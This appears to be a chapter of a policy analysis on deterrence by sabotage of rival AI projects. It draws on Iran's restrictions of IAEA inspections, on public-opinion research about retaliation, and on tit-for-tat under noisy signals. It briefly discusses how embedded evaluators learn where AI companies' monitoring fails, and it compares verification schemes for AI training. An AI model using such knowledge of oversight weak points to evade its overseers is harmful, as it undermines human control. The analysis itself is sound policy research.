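A government that wants to rebuild in secret can keep showing inspectors the old sites while it works elsewhere, as Iraq did after Osirak, or it can shut them out. An attacked state may shut inspectors out because it fears that the attacker will use their findings to plan the next strike, because it wants something in return for access, or because it has a new plant to hide. Iran has been closing its nuclear programme to inspectors in stages since 2020, sometimes after an attack and sometimes after criticism from the IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors.

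### How Iran closed its sites

Iran's parliament passed the law of December 2020 within days of the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. The law required more enrichment. It also required the government to end the extra inspections Iran had accepted in the 2015 agreement unless sanctions relief came within about two months. Parliament was already considering the bill before he died, so the killing probably sped it up rather than caused it.

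Iran carried out the threat in February 2021. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader access, including to places a state has not declared. It also stopped following a rule that requires a state to report a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. Under a stopgap deal, the IAEA's cameras kept running, but Iran held the recordings and promised to hand them over once sanctions ended.

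In June 2021 an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged the cameras there. Iran then refused for months to let the IAEA install new ones. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, complained that this was seriously affecting the agency's ability to restore its knowledge of the workshop, the Jerusalem Post reported. Iranian officials suggested that the saboteurs had used the cameras, and Grossi called the suggestion absurd. Iran agreed that December to let the agency install new cameras.

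The next loss came in June 2022, when Iran removed 27 cameras after the Board censured it for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran had begun switching cameras off shortly before the vote.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. The IAEA stopped inspections when the bombing began and had decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors for safety, so Iran did not cause the first gap in inspections. President Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks and concerns about safety. The suspension was a response to an attack, although Iran was also angry about the Board's finding.

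On 9 September 2025 in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an arrangement for inspecting every declared site, including the bombed ones. World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* notes that Iran would follow its own internal procedures first. UN sanctions returned on 28 September, and Iran called the arrangement void. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding an account of Iran's uranium, and Iran formally ended the arrangement the same day. Araghchi blamed the resolution, but Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* cites an IAEA report from a week earlier that found Iran had taken no steps to implement the arrangement.

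Inspectors did get into undamaged sites after the June 2025 attacks. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, records at least one visit to 12 of the 13 declared facilities that the attacks had missed. The thirteenth was an unfinished power plant with no nuclear material. The Bushehr power station is the only place inspectors have seen since the new war began on 28 February 2026, though press reports often wrongly say this has been the case since June 2025.

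On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran had warned that it would retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Inspectors were working in Bushehr three days after the vote, so the censure did not end the little access they still had.

Iran's refusals in November 2026 were responses to the war and to threats of further attacks. Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while President Trump threatened its nuclear facilities. On 15 November Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and the United States had met Iran's conditions. Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told the IAEA Board that Iran would judge each request separately. The Board's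 censures were also still a grievance. Najafi disputed the legality of its last three resolutions, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*.

Overall, attacks have reduced inspectors' access more than censures have. The 2022 censure led to the loss of cameras, but after attacks, inspectors lost their access under the Additional Protocol and to every bombed site.

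### What inspectors no longer know

| What the IAEA has to check | What it last knew |
|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60 per cent | An estimated 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg |
| All enriched uranium | An estimated 9,874.9 kg on the same date |
| The enrichment plant at Isfahan | Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, but inspectors have never seen it and do not know exactly where it is |
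| Centrifuges | No current count, because inspectors lost access to the workshops in February 2021 |
| Bushehr | Inspectors were there on 12–15 September 2026 |

Under the IAEA's guidelines, inspectors should make monthly checks of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and they have now missed about 17. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of this uranium is still at one site.

The IAEA concedes that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but in its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Grossi maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement "under any circumstances". When Iran wrote in February that removing the threats would make more cooperation possible, he replied that it could not make cooperation conditional on their removal. By November he was asking for less. An Associated Press story in Newsday reports that the IAEA urged Iran to consider "technical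 and gradual measures" and offered to send inspectors back at short notice.

Iran could also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. The Insider reports that on 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the leadership to consider leaving. Iran's safeguards agreement lasts only as long as its membership, so leaving would end the legal duty that Grossi keeps citing. Najafi claims that Iran is already entitled to suspend its safeguards obligations, but says it has not done so.

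### Inspection data and the next strike

Iran's most specific complaint is that whatever inspectors learn will reach Washington. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Iran argued that the United States, as a Board member, will inevitably hear the findings, and that there is no solid guarantee they won't be used for further attacks. According to Arab News' *Iran rules out UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites until war ends*, Gharibabadi said the IAEA probably wanted to see how well American weapons had worked.

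There is a precedent in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, a UN commission, UNSCOM, inspected Iraq's weapons programmes. Its inspectors left just before American and British air strikes in December 1998. Weeks later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Some of the information reportedly helped in choosing targets.

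No comparable evidence has emerged about the IAEA in Iran. Foreign intelligence services had found Iran's main enrichment sites long before 2025, and satellites photograph them constantly. But Iran can't rely on the agency to keep information confidential. The November report that recorded Iran's worries about leaks was confidential, but the Associated Press had seen it by the day it went to member states.

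The February report is a better test. In it, the IAEA told governments, apparently for the first time officially, that Iran had kept uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* notes that diplomats had already said much the same. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the report, but the IAEA's list of the damage to nuclear sites that spring includes Natanz, a heavy-water plant and the grounds of Bushehr, but not the tunnels. There is no visible sign that the information led the attackers to them.

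Iran's fear is still reasonable. An attacker would now want to know where the remaining uranium is, where the Isfahan plant is, and which of the bombed halls still work. Inspectors could reveal all of this, which is hard to learn from satellite images.

### Access as a bargaining chip

The stopgap deal of 2021 openly treated access as something to trade, since Iran kept the recordings as security for sanctions relief. Gharibabadi's conditions are similar. Grossi said the June 2026 memorandum required access, but Iran insisted key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

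Iran's conditions have also kept changing. In August Mohammad Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organisation, wanted an approved protocol for inspecting sites in wartime, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). By the end of November he wanted the IAEA to condemn the attacks first. A wartime protocol might ease Iran's security fears, but condemning a past attack would do very little to prevent another, which suggests that security isn't its only concern. The changes are consistent with a government that is bargaining, or with officials who haven't agreed on a position.

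Iran has gained little from bargaining over inspectors' access. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany offered to delay the return of UN sanctions if Iran restored access, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran signed the Cairo arrangement, but the three governments judged that Iran had not done enough, and the sanctions returned.

### Protecting a rebuild

The third reason is the hardest to test because there is no sign that Iran has started to rebuild the bombed facilities. Iran lets inspectors into ordinary reactors but not into damaged enrichment halls. A state hiding a new programme might do this, but so would a state that only feared another strike. JNS's *Iran* reports Eslami's claim that Iran puts nuclear facilities underground to protect them rather than to conceal them, but putting them underground does both.

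Shutting out inspectors may even be a poor way to hide a new plant. Iraq drew less attention by keeping its declared sites open, whereas a public refusal gives intelligence services a reason to look harder.

### Whether secrecy invites or deters an attack

When inspectors leave, other governments have to guess how advanced a programme is, and they will tend to guess high because their own security is at stake. A higher estimate makes a strike look more urgent, which gives the attacked state more reason to keep inspectors out. Iran's case shows part of this loop. The United States offers a reward for information on Iran's nuclear programme that inspectors might once have supplied, and Iran now cites the reward as a reason to refuse inspections.

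Secrecy can also protect the victim, because an attacker may not want to start a war over a target it cannot find. A rough inequality covers both effects. The attacker strikes if

p × r × V > C

Here p is the attacker's estimate of the chance that the victim is close to a bomb, r is the chance that a strike would stop it, V is what the attacker would lose if nobody stopped it, and C is what the attacker would lose by striking, including from retaliation.

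Let V = 100 and C = 10. With inspectors present, the attacker might put p at 0.05 and r at 0.9. A strike is worth 4.5, which is less than C, so the attacker holds back. If the inspectors leave and p rises to 0.2, a strike is worth 18 and the attacker goes ahead. But if it has also lost track of the uranium, so that r falls to 0.4, a strike is worth only 8 and the attacker holds back. With p at 0.2, secrecy protects the victim when it pushes r below 0.5. An attacker that plans for the worst might put p at 0.5, and would then strike even with r at 0.4.

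Iraq shows both effects. UN inspectors left in 1998 and did not return until November 2002. By then American intelligence had wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded in March 2003, although the returning inspectors had found no stockpiles. The United States had other motives, but four years without inspections had made the false conclusion easier to believe.

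After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran than about the United States, and that inspectors would have shown the Iranians where they could do Iraq the most damage. If he was telling the truth, his secrecy may have hidden Iraq's weak points from Iran while alarming the United States, a far stronger enemy.

North Korea did better. It expelled inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month, and tested a bomb in 2006 without being attacked. Uncertainty about its hidden facilities may have helped, but so did the artillery it had within range of Seoul. Iran has been closed to inspectors for longer than it was before the February attack, and there has been no major strike on its nuclear sites since, but it was also closed when that attack came.

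Transparency does not guarantee safety either. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Iran, calls it "the surest protection against attack". Yet inspectors were working in Iran when Israel attacked in June 2025, and were due to see the new Isfahan plant that day. The better argument is that fuller inspections, like those Iran allowed before 2021, would have left less to fear.

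### AI projects that stop letting outsiders in

MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to persuade reluctant rivals to open their data centres to inspection. Such pressure can work. Iran agreed to intrusive inspections in 2015 under heavy sanctions and the possibility of attack, though it also got sanctions relief and could reasonably expect that complying would keep it safe. In 2026 Iran refused inspections, citing the threat of attack. MAIM needs that threat to be permanent, so a state that took Iran's 2026 position would never admit inspectors.

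After actual sabotage, the victim would worry more specifically that anyone who had seen the project from inside might have been the source of the leak or might help the next attack. In the running example, somebody got into the training data, and the victim may not know how.

Outside evaluators would probably be the first inspectors shut out. The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would examine its work from inside the company, and that OpenAI pledged to do the same. Such evaluators learn how a company monitors its systems and where the monitoring fails, which is what a saboteur needs to know. They would also be easy to remove, because an AI company could end a voluntary arrangement in an afternoon. Iran, by contrast, needed a new law to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, which still calls the suspension invalid.

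Removing domestic evaluators might not make the project much more secure, since they have no duty to report to a rival. For the same reason, they reassure the rival less than foreign inspectors would, unless they publish their findings. If the evaluators left, the public would lose a check on the rebuilt model's safety, and the rival would lose one of its few independent accounts of what the project was doing.

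The channel for AI incidents between the United States and China carries much less risk, because each side chooses what it sends. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to the channel that September. A victim might still withhold reports, because reporting a ruined training run would tell the saboteur that the attack had worked. It might also close the channel in protest. China cut off several lines of military communication with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and the two countries agreed to restore them only in November 2023. If the AI channel closed after sabotage, the victim could not use it to ask whether the rival was responsible.

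Some kinds of verification would give an attacker much less to work with:

| Arrangement | What outsiders learn | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | What the sender chooses to report | Little, unless it confirms that an attack worked |
| National totals of chips and electricity use | The rough size of the effort | Little, since suppliers and satellites already give some idea |
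| Fingerprints of training records | Later, whether the records are genuine | Almost none until somebody opens the records |
| Sealed device that answers yes or no | Whether a training run is within an agreed limit | Little, if the device is secure |
| Embedded evaluators | How the models behave and how the company guards them | A great deal, if their notes leak |

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips regularly store fingerprints of the model they are training. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file. Changing the file changes the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. Inspectors could later examine a sample of chips and check that the developer's account of the training matched the stored fingerprints. A state worried about targeting could send those chips to a neutral laboratory, so that no inspector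 had to enter the data centre.

The sealed device is based on work on nuclear disarmament, where inspectors want to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design. The instrument takes detailed measurements inside a closed box and shows only a red or green light. Each side has to trust that the other has not tampered with the box, and a state that had been sabotaged would have good reason to suspect tampering.

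Delay would also make information less useful for targeting, because details of a finished training run help a saboteur less than details of one in progress. But if a run takes four months and the report comes six months after it starts, the rival learns of a bid for dominance two months too late to interrupt the training. Similarly, the IAEA wants monthly checks on highly enriched uranium because a state could quickly turn it into a weapon.

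Eslami's demand for a wartime protocol may have been a way of stalling, but the IAEA and Iran did lack an agreed procedure for inspecting bombed facilities. They had to negotiate one in Cairo while Iran was still angry and expecting another attack. Two AI powers could agree beforehand which checks would continue after sabotage, starting with those that reveal the least. The victim might still break the agreement, but it would have to refuse checks it had already accepted as safe.

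## Public anger and regime survival

Governments that retaliate or shut out inspectors often say that their people would accept nothing less. This may be true, but saying it to a rival is also useful because it makes a refusal to compromise look unavoidable. In the earlier retaliation inequality, public pressure is part of H, the domestic gain. The size of that pressure depends on what people know about the attack and what they can do to a government that ignores them.

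### Audience costs, provocation and rallies

Suppose a newspaper reveals that a rival corrupted the state's training run. The president's approval rises from 45 to 55 per cent. This is a rally effect, a rise in support for a leader during a crisis. The share of people who want to strike the rival also rises, from 20 to 40 per cent. This is provocation, because the attack has made people more willing to fight. The president then vows to retaliate but does nothing, and approval falls to 40 per cent. Part of that fall is an audience cost, the support a leader loses at home for backing down after a threat or an insult, and the rest would have happened anyway because rallies fade.

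When the public rallies behind a leader after an attack, the leader is freer to hold back as well as to retaliate. After Iranian students took American embassy staff hostage in November 1979, President Carter's approval rose from about a third to about 60 per cent within weeks, even though he had not used force. The rally faded while the hostages remained in Tehran, and he lost the election a year later.

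Provocation is more dangerous, because an attack meant to weaken a rival can instead give it a reason to fight. In an experiment designed to rule out other explanations, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found strong evidence that provocation exists, but only suggestive evidence that it comes from concerns about honour, vengeance and reputation.

### Why a humiliated government might have to hit back

The argument that public anger forces a government to retaliate has four premises:

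1. The public learns of the attack.
2. It blames a foreign state.
3. It wants the government to use force.
4. It can punish a government that holds back.

The argument can be weak even if each of its four premises is plausible. If each has a 70 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 24 per cent. Even if all four are true, a leader might prefer losing some support to fighting a war.

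The government also has some control over all four. It can hide the attack, call it an accident, praise patience or break up protests. China did several of these things in two crises with the United States.

### Belgrade and Hainan

| | Belgrade, May 1999 | Hainan, April 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | American bombs hit the Chinese embassy during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists | A Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided; the Chinese pilot died and the 24 Americans landed on Hainan island |
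| What China's government permitted | Several days of protests, in which crowds stoned the American embassy in Beijing | Angry newspaper articles and online comments |
| What it suppressed | News of President Clinton's apology, at first, and then the protests | Street protests |
| What it did to the United States | Suspended military contacts and talks on human rights and arms control | Held the crew for 11 days and demanded an apology |
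| How the crisis ended | The United States paid compensation, and trade talks resumed within months | The crew went home after an American letter of regret, and the plane followed in pieces |

In the Belgrade bombing, the first two premises held, and the third probably did too. The United States said it had used outdated maps and meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, but few Chinese people believed this. The Chinese government provided buses to take students to the protests, and Vice President Hu Jintao went on television to support lawful demonstrations and warn against extreme behaviour. The government then ended the protests without using force against the United States.

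In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013), Weiss explains why an authoritarian government might let such crowds gather. Protests in these states are risky for the government and hard to repress, so allowing them shows a rival that the government is under real pressure at home, while stifling them suggests that it wants room to settle. On this reading, China allowed protests in 1999 to show how seriously it took the bombing, and prevented them in 2001 to keep a deal possible.

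The Asan Forum's *Domestic Factors in China's International Relations Discourse* describes one view that popular nationalism drives China's foreign policy and an opposing view that the state manipulates that nationalism. The two crises fit the second view better, since the government started and stopped the protests. But its careful management of public anger suggests that it also worried about losing control.

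Neither crisis closely resembles sabotage. The United States called both events accidents, which gave China a reason to hold back, and China was far weaker then than it is now. The Chinese public may also have changed. Weiss finds from five surveys that Chinese attitudes are more hawkish than dovish, and that younger people may be more hawkish than their elders. Internet users and elites were even more hawkish, and a government hears from both groups more than from the average citizen.

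### Tough talk without action

Survey experiments can separate the effect of an insult from the effect of what leaders say about it. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two such experiments in China on the country's territorial and maritime disputes. One used an invented crisis, and the other reminded some respondents of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing.

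Li and Chen (2018) found something similar among 5,375 Chinese adults. Empty threats and commitments drew substantial disapproval of the government because people feared for China's international reputation. Together, the two sets of results suggest that a government can safely sound furious as long as it does not say what it will do. That may be one reason officials so often promise unspecified consequences.

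Complaining about an attack also carries a political risk. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that leaders who invoke a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough, so invoking one does not simply gain them support. This held whether the provocation was real, remembered, exaggerated or hypothetical. The evidence came from two survey experiments and a comparison around a real event. A government that announces sabotage to look vigilant therefore creates some of the public pressure to retaliate that it later says it cannot resist.

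A government can also reduce public pressure to retaliate. *Can China Back Down?*, based on an experiment about an imaginary clash with Japan, suggests that Chinese leaders might calm the public by threatening economic sanctions, invoking China's peaceful identity or accepting United Nations mediation. According to PoliSciData's summary of Weiss and Dafoe's results, approval also rose when propaganda linked restraint now to success later. That message would suit a state that has lost four months of AI progress, since its government could tell the public that it will respond by winning the AI race.

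These surveys measure approval, but Chinese citizens who disapprove of their government cannot vote it out. Li and Chen's interviews and other qualitative evidence suggest that citizens can complain in several other ways, but complaints threaten a leader much less than an election or a coup does. Respondents may also hide their disapproval, in which case the surveys understate it.

### Whether people want revenge for a cyberattack

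The embassy bombing in Belgrade killed journalists, and territorial disputes involve maps that Chinese children learn in school. A corrupted training run involves neither deaths nor familiar territory, so experiments on cyberattacks are a better guide to how people would react, although most of their respondents live in democracies.

Kreps and Das (2017), in *Warring from the Virtual to the Real*, asked 2,000 Americans how the United States should respond to a Russian cyberattack. Some read that the attack had drained money from banks, and others that it had caused nuclear meltdowns that killed hundreds or thousands of people. The study also varied the scale of the harm, whether Russia was "probably" or "almost certainly" involved, and whether both political parties accepted that assessment.

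Support for air strikes was about 32 percentage points higher after the deadly meltdowns than after the bank theft. Since roughly a third of all respondents supported air strikes, this implies about 17 per cent support after the theft and about 49 per cent after the meltdowns. The type of attack made no difference to support for sanctions or a cyber reply. Agreement between the parties added about 6 points to support for each of the three responses. Making the harm ten times larger added almost 4 points to support for air strikes, but this could have been chance. A meltdown is frightening for reasons besides the death toll, so the experiment probably overstates the effect of deaths alone.

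Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, kept the target the same. In October 2018 they showed 1,848 people in three countries a realistic television report about an attack on a railway by an unknown attacker. It either derailed a train and killed seven people or stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. A control group saw no report. Everyone then rated their support for missile strikes and cyber strikes from 1 (not at all) to 6 (absolutely):

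| What people saw | United States | Britain | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, seven deaths | 3.24 | 2.55 | 3.98 |
| Cyberattack, money stolen | 2.95 | 2.40 | 3.64 |
| Conventional attack, seven deaths | 3.21 | 2.80 | 4.23 |
| Conventional attack, money stolen | 3.07 | 2.53 | 4.07 |
| No report | 3.45 | 2.61 | 4.23 |

After controlling for age, politics and other differences, the cyber theft drew 0.39 points less support than the deadly conventional attack. The deadly cyberattack drew only 0.15 points less, a gap that could be due to chance. People seem to treat a cyberattack like a conventional attack once it kills someone. This result came mainly from Britain and Israel, and the differences among the American groups were too small to be reliable.

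Support depended more on the respondents' country than on the type of attack. Every Israeli group averaged above the midpoint of 3.5, and every American and British group averaged below it. Moving two steps to the right on a seven-step political scale raised support by about 0.5, more than the gap between the cyber theft and the deadly conventional attack. A state planning sabotage might therefore learn more about the likely public reaction by studying its rival's voters than by studying the details of its own plan.

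Shandler and colleagues conclude that anger, rather than anxiety or a sense of threat, connects attacks to support for retaliation. *Terrified or Enraged?*, an experiment with 5,499 Americans, also found that making people angry after news of terrorism increased their support for retaliation. In the railway experiment, however, the people who saw no report were the least angry but wanted strikes about as much as those who saw a deadly conventional attack. A follow-up study found that the people who saw no report had been imagining an attack with many deaths. Anger may well add to support for retaliation, but people can also favour it calmly when they imagine an attack that deadly.

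### When blame is uncertain

Kreps and Das found that saying a country was "almost certainly" rather than "probably" to blame had no appreciable effect on support for retaliation, perhaps because people barely noticed the difference. Percentages seem to have more effect. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a survey in which 2,025 people compared scenarios, such as one where intelligence services were 70 per cent sure that China was guilty and another where they were 40 per cent sure that Britain was. Support for retaliation fell as the percentage fell.

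Hedgecock and Sukin's *Responding to Uncertainty* varied the kind of attack, its effects, how sure the government was of the culprit, and how long the attack took to discover. Late discovery and uncertain blame reduced support for retaliation more than anything else, and covert physical attacks had much the same effect as covert cyberattacks. The scale of the harm made no clear difference. This may be compatible with the finding that deaths matter, since Kreps and Das also found little difference between hundreds of deaths and thousands. People may care whether anybody died and pay much less attention to how many.

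Real attacks have produced similar caution. After the SolarWinds hack of 2020, in which Russian spies got into American government networks through a software update, politicians from both parties called for retaliation. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reported survey evidence that the public was highly sceptical of retaliating. But scholars mostly regard such hacks as spying, and people might react differently to deliberate damage.

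Members of the public don't choose the targets, and soldiers may think differently. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, gave 735 cadets at the American military academy a scenario in which a cross-border attack in Somalia caused casualties among four American soldiers and eight civilians. The attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor, and the attack was either armed or cyber. Cadets were more likely to escalate after deniable attacks, but they chose milder responses.

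Part of this result may come from how the researchers counted escalation. They counted answering a cyberattack with an armed attack, and answering a proxy's attack by hitting its sponsor. Cadets responding to an armed attack by the Iranian army had almost no way to escalate by this standard. The finding that cadets preferred milder replies to deniable attacks is less open to this objection. It also agrees with another study, reported in The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), which found that the public prefers to answer cyberattacks by cyber means. That study found no clear line between severe and less severe attacks, so a government cannot count on the public staying calm up to some known limit.

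### Iran's government and its public

Iranian opinion is hard to measure because the state punishes dissent, so people have good reason to be careful with pollsters. Their behaviour gives some indication. When Israel attacked in June 2025, its prime minister urged Iranians to rise up against their government, but they did not, and some of the government's critics condemned the attack. The lack of an uprising is weak evidence that Iranians rallied behind the government, though, because during an air war people are sheltering or fleeing and the police are hunting for spies.

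Any rally in public support for Iran's government was short. In late December 2025, the currency's collapse set off nationwide protests that turned against the government, which killed thousands of people while suppressing them in January. When the United States and Israel attacked at the end of February, Iran fired back almost at once. Such a divided public could hardly have pressured the government into retaliating, and had no time to try. The killing of Ali Khamenei and the threat to the government's survival explain the retaliation much better.

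The fourth premise may still be true of a smaller audience. Iran's military commanders and senior clerics are a far greater threat to its leaders than ordinary Iranians are, and a government that has just lost its top leader probably depends on them more. If they see restraint as weakness, an unpopular government may retaliate to keep their loyalty.

Officials say the public supports them. In Tehran Times' *Iran has identified key US economic targets across the region*, the security chief Mohsen Rezaei acknowledges that the blockade is hurting ordinary people but claims that they blame Washington and will endure. He also says that Trump may be planning to use economic pressure to stir up unrest and plant armed groups among the demonstrators. Whether or not that is true, he evidently thinks large protests are possible. IBTimes UK reports record inflation and a severe currency crisis, conditions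 much like those that led to protests a year earlier.

The pressure to reconsider Iran's nuclear doctrine comes from this elite. On 12 November 2026 the Assembly of Experts raised withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and called for a review of the country's defence doctrine. The Insider cites a New York Times report from earlier that month that a growing number of clerics and officials wanted to drop Iran's commitment not to build nuclear weapons. Khamenei had backed that commitment with a religious ruling, and his death may make it easier to abandon.

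Some of these clerics may sincerely believe that a bomb would have prevented two wars, while others may want to give Iran's negotiators a threat to use. The Assembly only asked the leadership to consider a change, which carries little risk and resembles the bluster that Chinese respondents approved of. The calls show that attacks have made a nuclear weapon easier to advocate within Iran's establishment, but they are almost no evidence of how many Iranians want one.

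### American voters

The American experience of 2026 counts against the fourth premise, because voters may have punished Republicans for the use of force. The party lost ground in the November midterm elections, and Vice President Vance blamed the war. According to IBTimes UK, CNN reported that Trump then publicly removed Vance from the Iran negotiations.

Vance's explanation is plausible, since the war raised fuel prices and dragged on for months, but he is a politician explaining a defeat. Republicans would probably have lost some House seats without a war, because the president's party has done so in all but two midterm elections since 1945. Trump's apparent reluctance to resume full-scale fighting that month fits the idea that the result restrained him, although he was already looking for an agreement in the spring.

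The United States also started this war, so the election cannot show how Americans would react if a rival sabotaged one of their AI projects. Their reaction to the September 2001 attacks may be a better guide, at least if the sabotage killed people. President Bush's approval rose from about 50 to about 90 per cent within two weeks of the attacks, and most Americans supported the invasion of Afghanistan. His party gained seats in the 2002 midterms, one of the two exceptions to the midterm pattern.

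Voters in a democracy may demand a strike in the week after an attack and resent its consequences a year later. A leader therefore has more reason to meet the demand if they expect an election soon, and more reason to resist it if they expect a long conflict.

### Hidden damage and visible fires

A corrupted training run would probably create very little public pressure to retaliate. It would kill nobody, it may take months to discover, and the evidence about who did it is likely to be uncertain and secret. In the experiments, each of these factors generally lowered support for retaliation.

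A government will find it harder to hide an attack if a private developer runs the project. American rules require a publicly traded company to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, although the Attorney General can delay disclosure on national security grounds. If the public later learns that the government hid the attack, people will be angry at the government as well as the rival, and the government could try to redirect that anger at the rival by retaliating late.

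A missile strike on a data centre is much harder to conceal. People film the fire, customers lose services, and the debris may show who made the missile. If technicians die, the attack more closely resembles the cases in which support for strikes was highest. A government that wanted restraint would then have to argue for it in public.

How much the public cares about an attack will also depend on who owns the building. China has treated the technology company Huawei as a national champion. Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief at America's request in December 2018. Nine days later, China detained two Canadians, and it released them only when she went free in 2021. Many Chinese people were angry about the arrest, but the government acted so fast that its own interest in the company more likely explains the detentions.

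American AI companies are less popular at home, judging by November's local votes to restrict data centres. Someone who opposes a data centre because of its noise or electricity use may still be outraged when a foreign state bombs it. But a president who asked for sacrifices to avenge a corrupted model would have to persuade people that the loss was theirs and not just the company's. The easiest way would be to call the incident an attack on the nation, but the president would then find it harder to settle for a small response.

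Rivals could prepare for public anger before a crisis. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* recommends that China, the United States and their neighbours discuss the role of Chinese public opinion and take it into account in their arrangements for controlling crises. Two AI powers could agree, for example, to talk privately for a few days before either makes a public accusation. This would work for a ruined training run but not for a fire at a data centre, because journalists would be asking who caused it within an hour.

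## How tit-for-tat behaves when signals are noisy

Two governments that keep public anger under control can still fall into a cycle of attacks if one of them misreads the other. Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the version used here, each round lasts a few months, and each state either sabotages its rival's AI project or refrains:

| | B refrains | B sabotages |
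|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A sabotages** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

In any single round, A does better by sabotaging. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B refrains, and 1 instead of 0 if B sabotages. The same is true for B, so if they played only once, both would sabotage and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had refrained. Playing repeatedly gives them a reason to refrain, because each can punish an attack in the next round.

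The best-known way to do this is tit-for-tat, in which a state refrains in the first round and then copies its rival's last move. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments in which computer programs played this game, and tit-for-tat won both. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) revived the surviving programs and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns. But in those games every player saw its opponent's moves correctly.

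### One misread signal

Noise means errors that make a peaceful act look hostile or a hostile act look peaceful. Here two tit-for-tat states start at peace, and A twice mistakes an accident for an attack:

| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refrains | Refrains | 3, 3 | A's training run fails by accident and A blames B |
| 2 | Sabotages | Refrains | 5, 0 | None |
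| 3 | Refrains | Sabotages | 0, 5 | None |
| 4 | Sabotages | Refrains | 5, 0 | A has another accident and blames B again |
| 5 | Sabotages | Sabotages | 1, 1 | None |
| 6 | Sabotages | Sabotages | 1, 1 | None |

In round 2, A thinks it is retaliating, but B sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates in round 3. As Geritz (2011) points out in the lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, they would then take turns attacking forever unless there was another error. Each would average 2.5 points a round instead of 3, even though neither had broken its rule against attacking first.

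A second error can worsen the conflict or end it. In round 4, A's mistake leads to mutual sabotage. If B had instead failed to notice A's attack in that round, both would have refrained in round 5, restoring peace.

The long-run result follows from counting these errors. Let m be the chance that a state misreads its rival's move in any round, in either direction. The chance that neither state errs is (1 − m)², the chance that only A errs is m(1 − m), the chance that only B errs is the same, and the chance that both err is m². Each of the game's four outcomes can follow from any of the four, and each time a different one of these combinations is needed. If all four outcomes are equally likely now, the chance of mutual restraint in the next round is therefore

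¼ × [(1 − m)² + 2m(1 − m) + m²] = ¼

because the terms in the bracket add up to 1. The same sum gives a quarter for each of the other outcomes. Wherever the two states start, they drift towards this even split, and their average payoff falls from 3 to (3 + 5 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

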